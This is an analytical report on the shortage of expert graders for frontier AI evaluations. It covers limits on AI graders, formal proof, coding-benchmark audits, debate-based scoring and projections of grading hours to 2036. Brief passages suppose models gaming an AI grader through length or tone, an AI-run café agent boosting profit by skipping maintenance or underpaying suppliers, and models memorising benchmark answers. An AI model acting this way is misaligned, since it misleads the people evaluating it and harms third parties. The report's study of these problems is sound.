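Experts can also correct an AI grader's average score without improving the grader. Suppose an AI grader marks 10,000 answers and accepts 85% of them. Experts then mark 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random, and accept 81%, while the AI grader accepted 86% of the same 500. The AI grader's acceptance rate is therefore about 5 percentage points too high, and subtracting 5 points from 85% gives a corrected score of 80%.

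Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this method can save. A label here is one expert verdict on one output. If ρ is the correlation between the AI grader's verdicts and the experts', and AI verdicts are unlimited, then:

**Expert labels needed with an AI grader = labels needed without one × (1 − ρ²)**

Researchers have proved that ρ², the squared correlation between the AI grader's marks and the experts' marks, is at most one half when the AI grader is no more accurate than the model it is judging. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without AI then still needs at least 500 to measure the model's score equally precisely, however many answers the AI grader marks.

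The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. An AI grader that rejects 50 of the correct answers and accepts 50 of the 100 incorrect ones agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers.

| | AI grader accepts | AI grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 850 | 50 |
| Incorrect answers | 50 | 50 |

Although the AI grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers, half of the answers it rejects are correct, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The squared correlation (ρ²) between its grades and the experts' is about 0.2, so using the grader reduces the number of expert labels the evaluation needs by only a fifth, to about 800.

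The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each output is either right or wrong, and the experts' verdict counts as the truth.
- Experts label a random sample of outputs.
- The AI grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.
- The aim is an unbiased estimate of the model's average score.

The limit still holds for the standard correction method when the AI grader gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on two older benchmarks, and the saving stayed below a factor of two in nearly all cases. The exceptions occurred when leading models judged a much weaker one.

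An AI grader that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more. In the best case, for an evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without AI:

| AI grader's mistakes for every 100 the model makes | Fewest expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 250 |
| 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 50 |

One way to bring AI graders closer to human experts is to use a stronger model as the grader, but none may be available when the newest model needs testing. The other is to make judging easier than doing the task. MKA does this with rubrics, since checking that a cell contains the right total is much easier than building the spreadsheet. Its error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.84, so about 160 expert labels combined with AI grades would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert labels alone. This calculation treats each criterion as a separate question, so the real saving may be smaller.

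A specialised grader could also avoid the limit if there are enough expert verdicts to train it on. Singh, Xu and colleagues note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) that such graders often outperform larger general models that only receive instructions. But these graders learn from the outputs of existing models, so organisers have to check that they still work on the outputs of later ones.

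The specialists in the thin field described in the first section had 400 hours available, which would be just enough if AI graders halved their marking. If AI graders saved only a fifth, the specialists would still have 600 hours of marking to do. Even that saving is optimistic, because the correction needs a large pool of answers for the AI grader to mark, and the field had only five items.

### Answers beyond both the grader and the experts

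High agreement doesn't guarantee that an AI grader will rank the best models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that with 96% agreement, two models can be up to 8 percentage points apart and still come out in the wrong order. This worst case requires the errors to favour one model and count against the other, but leading models are often only a few points apart.

An AI grader can even rank models in exactly the reverse order when all of them are better than the grader. Suppose an AI grader writes its own answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two stronger models both answer those 80 correctly. On the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15. Because the key is wrong on those 20, the grader gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

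| Model | True score | Score from the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |

When the model being graded gets a question right and the AI grader gets it wrong, the model's score suffers. Experts who knew the answer would notice this at once, but on the hardest questions, experts may make the same mistakes as the AI grader.

Medicine may be approaching this situation. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) tested models on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' questions. They also collected answers from physicians in the matching specialty, who had web access and unlimited time. The best AI system outscored the physicians. Physicians also wrote the scoring rubrics, so a model gets no credit for a useful point that the rubric's author didn't think of, and may lose no points for an error that the author didn't foresee.

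An AI grader can look better when it makes the same mistakes as experts. Suppose it agrees with experts on 96% of 950 ordinary answers. Another 50 answers contain a flaw that neither the experts nor the AI grader can see, so both accept all 50. Overall agreement rises to 96.2% because of the answers that both got wrong. To find these flaws, organisers need a different kind of check, such as the result of a later experiment or a critique that shows experts exactly where to look.

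## Evaluations that need fewer human judgments

Experts don't need to grade an answer when a computer can check every step of it. Mathematicians can make a proof checkable this way by writing it in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

### Machine-checked proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, and it is 17 million lines long. At one line per second, reading it would take about 4,700 hours. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

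- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement, according to two comparison programs.
- Lean's kernel and several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Computers did almost all the work on the last three grounds. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled on the day of release, and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The first ground depends on work that people had done earlier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory vetted it.

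A formal statement of a theorem can easily be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would probably be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice. If the statement covered only whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, there would be none to check, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

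The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and experts had already approved it. The company Axiom recently formalised a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions for its meaning. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

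OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 left far more for people to do. About 45% came with Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically checked whether the formal statements matched the papers.

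OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. None of them had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A machine check of the full argument would have caught the error.

Roughly 400 manuscripts had no code. First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours on each proof, counting their two days at Harvard as 16 working hours. At that rate, refereeing each of the 400 manuscripts once would take about 4,900 hours, or just under three years of full-time work. The real figure is probably higher, because First Proof limited its proofs to 12 pages.

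Machine checking saves the most time when many models attempt the same problems. In the first section's example, people needed 30,000 hours a year to mark 50 models on 200 items. If two experts instead spent four hours each on every item's formal statement, they would need a one-time total of 1,600 hours. The specialism with 200 members would contribute 40 of those hours, instead of 750 a year. Some of its members may not know Lean and would have to work with someone who does.

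Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, doubt that machine-checked proof can solve the problem in general, because many tasks are hard to formalise and a formal specification can be wrong. They also argue that if an AI-written formal proof is too long for people to inspect, evaluators have to trust the AI that wrote it. The Riemann proof is a good counterexample to that last point, since the programs that checked it did not depend on Claude being trustworthy. The other two objections still apply, and they rule out machine-checked proof for most legal, medical and business work.

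A checked proof can also leave mathematicians with a lot to read. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". But an evaluation only requires knowing whether the proof is correct, so it can use a proof that nobody yet understands.

### Software that passes its tests

Most programming evaluations run a model's code against tests. This takes less work than proof but is much less reliable, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, has 500 tasks taken from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and changes the code. It passes if hidden tests show that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

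The projects' programmers wrote many of those tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject a correct fix that works differently. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates before it chose the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

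| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail the task never mentions | 49 | A function must have one particular name |
| Tests check behaviour the task never asks for | 26 | The tests cover three bugs and the task describes one |
| Other | 7 | |

OpenAI audited the tasks that were hardest for its model, and faulty tests make a task look hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500. If a model could pass those only by luck or from memory, the highest score it could get without either would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Memorization was also a problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

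OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It later also audited SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the evaluation was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

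The agents did best at finding faults that make a task unfair. They were worse at noticing tests that check too little, which they identified as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also used AI to look for faults, had a human auditor review those the AI flagged in the tasks themselves, and kept 642 of the 731 tasks after repairs.

Tests that check too little let wrong answers pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to find such tests. AI writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject those fixes. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all of the top 30 entries changed rank. But some of the new tests were too strict. Before the main run, the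 SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the original fix.

OpenAI's three rounds of review add up to at least 7,355 reviews. If each took an hour, they would take one person about four years of full-time work, which the software profession can easily supply. Yet OpenAI abandoned both evaluations after these reviews. It now recommends tasks that experts write privately and trained people grade as a whole, as in GDPval, and concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

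Formal proof could replace the tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a formal specification for each SWE-bench Verified task. One task concerns a charting program that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the chart's boundary to enclose every point and each side to touch at least one. The second requirement rules out a program that always draws an enormous boundary.

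Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the tasks on its own, but about a quarter of its fixes that passed every test failed on other inputs, which implies a true score of around 64%. With a correct formal specification, its score on the tests rose to 95%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The paper reports that only 56% of those specifications passed an audit by other AI models, but its separate failure rates for solved and unsolved tasks imply that fewer than half passed.

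Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what a person meant in ordinary language. Their agents could consult the original fix and the human-written tests, so people had already decided much of what each program should do. On a new task, somebody would have to make those decisions first.

### Models that attack each other's answers

Many tasks have neither a formal specification nor good tests, and experts may still be unable to judge a whole answer. Marro and colleagues say that ordinary benchmarking stops working when at least one of these is true:

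- People can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- People can't verify the reference answers.
- Judging a complete answer takes more time or understanding than people have.
- People can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

Their alternative relies on the fact that one error is often easier to check than a whole solution. A mathematician who could not vet a 50-page proof might still confirm that one line doesn't follow from the line before it. The procedure has five steps:

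1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and one confirmed fault removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the model that wrote the question wins.
3. The question's writer either accepts the answer or names a specific error, with evidence such as a counterexample. It can also object that a crucial step is missing.
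4. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the models not involved in the dispute vote on it.
5. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise a person rules on that objection alone.

An answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. A statistical model then estimates each AI model's strength from these results:

**Chance that an answer survives = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − s))**

Here *s* is the strength of the answering model and *d* is the difficulty of the question. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when *s* is higher by 2, it is 88%. Nobody has to label questions as easy or hard, because the calculation estimates difficulty from which models failed.

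Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions | 352 |
| Pairs of a question and a model to answer it | 2,464 |
| Pairs left after removing faulty questions | 1,897 |
| Answers that the question's writer challenged | 618 |
| Disputed answers that went to people | 44 |

People also ruled on 17 disputes about the questions and their reference answers, and on 125 disputes from preliminary runs and earlier attempts at writing questions. All 186 rulings took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

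This could help a field with few experts a great deal. In the first section's example, specialists have 400 hours a year to mark 250 answers, from 50 models on five items. If three specialists each spent an hour on every answer, they would need 750 hours in total. If they reviewed only the answers that led to disputes, and a fifth did, they would need 150.

The evidence that the resulting scores are accurate is weaker. They had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the eight models' results in mathematics contests, but the models differed widely in ability. On AIME 2025, one of those contests, four models scored between 89% and 96% and the other four between 6% and 20%. Almost any sensible method would separate those two groups. The top four also answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, according to a stronger model, so the questions were too easy to rank them well. The experiment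 therefore doesn't show that the method can compare leading models, which is what evaluators would need it to do.

The rankings also stayed nearly the same when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could adjudicate between models much stronger than themselves. But people had decided only about 2% of the outcomes, so replacing them could hardly change a ranking of models this far apart.

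A surviving answer can still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was below half a percent for pairs of leading models, which is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. If every critic shares the mistake, none of them objects and no person sees the answer. Organisers could have experts check a random sample of unchallenged answers, although this would use some of the hours saved. They could also run stronger critics on the old answers later without writing new questions.

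The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and they could skip anything outside their competence. They could also use language models to understand the problem, so they reached some verdicts with a model's help. An evaluator that wanted independent verdicts would have to forbid this, and the verdicts might then take longer than half an hour.

Mathematics also suits the method unusually well. A business plan, by contrast, can be bad without containing a false statement, leaving a critic with no specific error to show an adjudicator. Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis.

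### Waiting for real outcomes

An organiser can instead score models against real events, for example by asking the models to forecast them. People still have to write questions with clear conditions for yes and no, and rule on ambiguous outcomes. They do this once per question, however many models take part.

Forecasting evaluations need many questions and can take a long time to produce results. Suppose one model correctly predicts 75% of yes-or-no events and another predicts 70%. If their mistakes are independent, an organiser needs about 600 questions to tell them apart with 95% confidence. If the questions take a year to resolve, newer models will probably have replaced both by then. Questions that resolve within weeks avoid this delay but don't show whether a model can forecast further ahead.

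Laboratory results can settle questions on which experts disagree, but producing them may take more skilled labour than grading. If 50 models each proposed 200 experiments, and each experiment took 20 hours of laboratory work, the total would be 200,000 hours, nearly seven times the marking time in the first section's example. Asking models to predict results that a laboratory already has but hasn't published takes much less work, since one experiment can test every model. However, a model that predicts results well may still be poor at choosing experiments.

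Businesses run by AI agents come closest to the work that evaluators care about. Epoch AI points to Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more such projects, probably as repeated case studies rather than conventional benchmarks. Profit is easy to read from the accounts, but it also depends on the location, the weather and the staff. If a café's monthly profit varies by about $5,000 for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a better agent adds $1,000 a month, detecting that difference reliably would take around 200 months of trading for each agent, or 17 cafés for a year.

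Outcomes that are easy to measure can also be misleading. An agent could raise the café's profit for a year by skipping maintenance or underpaying suppliers, so someone would have to check how it made the money. Evaluations of AI research are also expensive, because realistic experiments need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI adds that the most important AI research happens inside AI companies, where outsiders can see little of it.

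### Giving up part of the old recipe

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a useful new benchmark has to drop at least one feature of the classic recipe (text-only, easily graded tasks that take a few hours and that experts did better than AI), and that dropping any of them takes more time and money. The amount of work for graders depends on which features are dropped.

| Feature dropped | Example | Main human work |
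|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps in a manual | Preparing tasks and answers |
| Tasks of a few hours | Writing an efficient C compiler | Writing a specification and tests |
| Easy grading | Submitting an article to a law review | Judging every submission |
| Experts do better than AI | Solving an open mathematics problem | Choosing problems and programming the check |

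Adding pictures is the easiest option. Staff at Epoch AI photographed the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right. One person without specialist knowledge can build a similar test in a week. But such tests could saturate quickly because AI's visual reasoning is improving fast.

Evaluations that don't require experts to outperform models are more useful for a field with few experts. The FrontierMath project now includes open problems that mathematicians have tried to solve, and a program can check any proposed solution. In AlgoTune, models try to speed up numerical programs, and a computer measures the result. Neither needs an expert who already knows the answer, and a score on AlgoTune can keep rising after models pass the best human attempt. This approach only works when a program can check or score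 a solution, which excludes many of the questions that people hire experts to answer.

For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using the judges of existing competitions and awards. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Evaluators could also enter AI work for short-story prizes or best-paper awards at conferences. Evaluators would not have to recruit and train graders, but the judges would still have to read every entry. An annual prize might accept one story from each of five models, but not hundreds from each of 50. Conferences have even less spare capacity, given how many of their reviewers already rely on AI.

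### Taste, ethics and acceptable risk

No later event will settle whether a short story is good or whether a joke at a funeral is cruel. For questions like these, human opinion is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, so evaluators can't treat it only as an imperfect way to find the right answer.

There are good reasons to use AI graders here. To learn which of two stories most readers would prefer, an organiser only needs an AI grader that can predict readers' reactions. In the earlier comparisons on European business cases and German tax law, AI graders followed the experts' average closely even where individual experts disagreed a lot. An AI grader can also apply a published standard to a million answers without getting tired, and anyone can rerun it to check for bias.

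But the AI grader's predictions come from past human verdicts, and tastes change. Developers also train models to score well, so models may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, such as long answers or a certain tone. Scores could then rise without readers liking the stories any better. An organiser would notice this only by regularly asking people what they think of the stories.

A single verdict also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people find an answer to an ethical question acceptable and 40% find it seriously wrong. An AI grader that predicts the majority view returns "acceptable", and the results don't show that 40% objected. The grader could report the predicted split instead, but someone would still have to decide whether a 60% majority is enough.

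Evaluations of public taste and everyday ethics won't run short of human judges, because nearly every adult is qualified. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the size of a majority to within about three percentage points, and at ten minutes each, their judgments would take about 167 hours in total. Research taste has far fewer qualified judges. Perhaps only a few dozen people can say whether a new question in string theory is worth a year's work, and an AI grader trained on their past choices might undervalue the unusual ideas that evaluators most want to find.

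Deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves estimating the risk and choosing whether to take it. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills one person and a one-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 1,000 both mean 0.1 expected deaths, but someone could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. AI may become better than people at estimating such probabilities, but a better estimate doesn't determine which risk to accept. There is a good argument for leaving that choice to the people who would bear the risk, or to officials they can vote out.

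A government can apply the same risk limit to many models, so setting one takes few hours, but checking whether a model meets it takes expertise. A minister who knows no virology can decide that a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident is too high. But if the only estimate comes from an AI model and is too low, and the real chance is one in 100, the minister needs a virologist to find the mistake.

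## Past forecasts of expert shortages and a projection to 2036

Whether a minister can find that virologist in 2036 depends on how many experts there are then, and past forecasts of expert numbers have often been wrong.

### The shortage of scientists that never came

In April 1987, a policy division of the NSF projected that American universities would award 692,000 too few bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, or about 27,000 a year, according to an audit official's testimony to Congress (Wells 1992, *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study*). Press reports usually gave the total as 675,000 missing scientists and engineers.

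Peter House, who led the analysis, described the method to Mervis in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. His team started with the number of college-age Americans, which was falling, and applied the share who earn science and engineering degrees, which had been stable for three decades. This predicted fewer graduates. To predict a shortage, the team also needed a figure for demand, and it used the number of graduates from 1984 to 1986, when supply was at its peak.

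Suppose universities award 200,000 degrees a year at the peak and 170,000 later. This method gives a shortfall of 30,000 a year even if employers want only 150,000 graduates.

*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reported that a panel of experts told a House of Representatives subcommittee in April 1992 that the predicted shortage "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. House replied that he had meant to describe a hypothetical situation. Under questioning, he conceded that he had boasted in a book about how widely people accepted the study's assumptions. Of the nine people the NSF had named as reviewers of the study, eight told Wells's office that they had not formally reviewed it, and the ninth couldn't remember.

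The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) later examined why the NSF's models had failed. They missed a recession, the end of the Cold War, and the abolition of mandatory retirement, which kept older professors in their posts. Few forecasters could have predicted all three. But the models also left out wage changes, immigration and movement between fields, which their builders knew about. For example, only a third of people with a bachelor's degree who worked in computer science had studied it. Many students who began doctorates in the late 1980s expecting a good job market did not find one.

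The same omissions would make a forecast about graders unreliable. If graders were scarce, organisers would raise pay, recruit abroad, or have people mark fewer answers. An analyst who multiplied today's marking hours by the growth in AI models and compared the result with the number of experts willing to grade today would miss these responses, and could wrongly predict a shortage.

These adjustments work much less well in a field with few experts. *Testimony of Michael S. Teitelbaum* (2007), given to Congress, reported that researchers had found no general shortage of scientists and engineers, but that this did not rule out isolated shortages in narrow fields or very new technologies. Teitelbaum also warned that employers, universities and funding agencies benefit when people believe in a shortage. Expert marketplaces now have a similar interest.

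Teitelbaum's testimony also suggests that a burst of public money would be a poor way to create graders. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from $13.6 billion to $27.3 billion between 1998 and 2003. Universities used research grants to take on more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but the number of permanent posts grew much less. When the budget stopped growing, competition for grants got worse than before the doubling, and young scientists suffered most.

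### Radiologists after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, made the opposite kind of forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Ten years later the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY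 Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Demand grew in radiology too. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. An ageing population and wider health insurance coverage also contributed.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, argues that Hinton could have been right about how well AI would read images and still wrong to tell people to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and that he expected radiologists to work with AI.

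Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed his advice and stopped accepting trainees in 2016, four or five years' worth of new radiologists would be missing by 2026. With 30-year careers, that is roughly 15% of the profession. The doctor writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Radiology is a better guide to the supply of graders than to the demand for them. It gives some reason to expect that many doctors will still be practising in 2036, because AI can take over one of their tasks without replacing them. But marking is only one task, and no law requires a physician to sign off a benchmark score, so organisers could hand marking to AI much sooner than hospitals could replace radiologists.

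### Projected shortages of doctors

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) regularly commissions forecasts for the whole medical profession. The latest, *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors in 2036, its final year, according to Becker's ASC's *US faces potential shortage of 86,000 physicians by 2036*. The 2021 edition projected a shortage of 37,800 to 124,000 by 2034, according to ASAHP, an association of health-profession schools. Becker's ASC gives a higher range for the 2021 edition, but its figures are for 2033, so they probably come from an earlier edition.

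Nobody can yet check these forecasts against what happened. The top of the range has fallen by 38,000, even though the target year is two years later, mainly because the newer report allows for growth in residency posts, the training jobs that new doctors need. That growth is hypothetical, and the shortage could be worse if hospitals don't get the money for it. The AAMC represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, which would benefit from extra funding. Still, it clearly improved on the NSF's method by giving a range and allowing for a policy response.

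Even a shortage of 86,000 doctors in 2036 would not necessarily leave too few to grade AI evaluations. The forecast is about doctors for patient care, which is needed all year, while a grader might work only 20 hours. A shortage would affect evaluation mainly by making doctors busier and more expensive to hire.

### How capable AI may be by 2036

How much grading is left for people depends on how capable AI becomes, and forecasts of that differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. In the latest large survey it covers, the median researcher expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

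The same researchers did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. Different wording in the two questions may explain part of the 69-year gap, but the gap also fits what happened in radiology, where better image analysis did not eliminate the job.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If so, AI would outperform human graders in nearly every field long before 2036.

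Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely thanks to AI. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. Since one new estimate changed the forecast this much, it could change again, especially as METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

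*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI models did on over 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary work. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, which an expert might still send back.

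Higher success rates can increase the amount of marking. An organiser who wants to study 50 failures has to mark about 125 answers if a model succeeds 60% of the time, but 1,000 if it succeeds 95% of the time.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for such a result. But Todd notes that AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes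 problem about fluid flow. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis, and their proof passed the Lean community's checks.

Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Forecasters in general have lately underestimated AI's abilities. Todd and most others were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and those who expected it to replace workers quickly overestimated its speed.

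### Inputs for a projection

The projection below applies the two sums from the first section to American medicine and to one research specialism in mathematics. It also counts the time experts spend writing items and spreads that time over the evaluation's useful life.

No published count exists for several of these inputs, so the table marks them as assumptions.

| Input | Medicine | Mathematics specialism | Basis |
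|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested per year | 50 | 50 | Assumption, from the first section |
| Items | 1,000 | 5 | Assumption |
| Graders per answer | 3 | 3 | GDPval used three, First Proof two or three |
| Hours per grading | 1 | 4 | Rounded from GDPval and First Proof |
| Hours to write and check an item | 10 | 30 | Assumption for medicine, TasteVal for mathematics |
| Useful life | 14 months | 14 months | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
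| People in the field | 1,000,000 | 190 | Rounded current number of US doctors; a field of 200 that shrinks by 5% |
| Share qualified | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
| Share willing | 1% | 20% | Assumption |
| Hours each gives per year | 20 | 20 | First Proof's referees gave about 16 |

The share of doctors willing to grade is low because they are busy and well paid, but it still gives 5,000 graders, far more than the 262 physicians who contributed to HealthBench. Mathematicians in a small field are more likely to know the organisers and care about the problems, so their assumed share in the table is one fifth.

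Medicine would then supply 1,000,000 × 50% × 1% × 20 = 100,000 hours a year, and the mathematics specialism would supply 190 × 50% × 20% × 20 = 380 hours. Without AI grading, marking would take 150,000 hours in medicine and 3,000 in mathematics. Writing would add about 8,600 hours in medicine and 130 in mathematics.

### If AI graders take half the marking, or nearly all of it

Under the twofold limit, AI graders that are no more accurate than the models they judge can reduce human marking by at most half. Reducing it much further requires better graders or outputs that are easier to check than to produce. Here "nearly all" means 95% of the marking.

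| | Medicine | Mathematics specialism |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours available** | **100,000** | **380** |
| Hours needed without AI grading | 158,600 | 3,130 |
| Hours needed if AI marks half | 83,600 | 1,630 |
| Hours needed if AI marks 95% | 16,100 | 280 |

Medicine has enough graders in both cases with AI grading, but the mathematics specialism has enough only if AI does at least about 92% of the marking. Below that share, money would help little. At $300 an hour, 1,630 hours would cost about $490,000, which a large AI company could easily pay. But even if twice as many specialists agreed to grade and each gave twice as many hours, they would supply only 1,520 hours.

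The next table shows the hours needed divided by the hours available, so a value above 1 means a shortage. Each row changes only one input.

| Change | Medicine, AI marks half | Medicine, AI marks 95% | Mathematics, AI marks half | Mathematics, AI marks 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| 100 models a year, or twice the hours per grading | 1.6 | 0.24 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| 200 models a year | 3.1 | 0.39 | 16 | 1.9 |
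| Only 10 models a year | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Useful life of 4 months | 1.05 | 0.38 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| One grader per answer | 0.34 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.47 |
| Half as many people qualified | 1.7 | 0.32 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many people willing | 0.42 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 0.37 |
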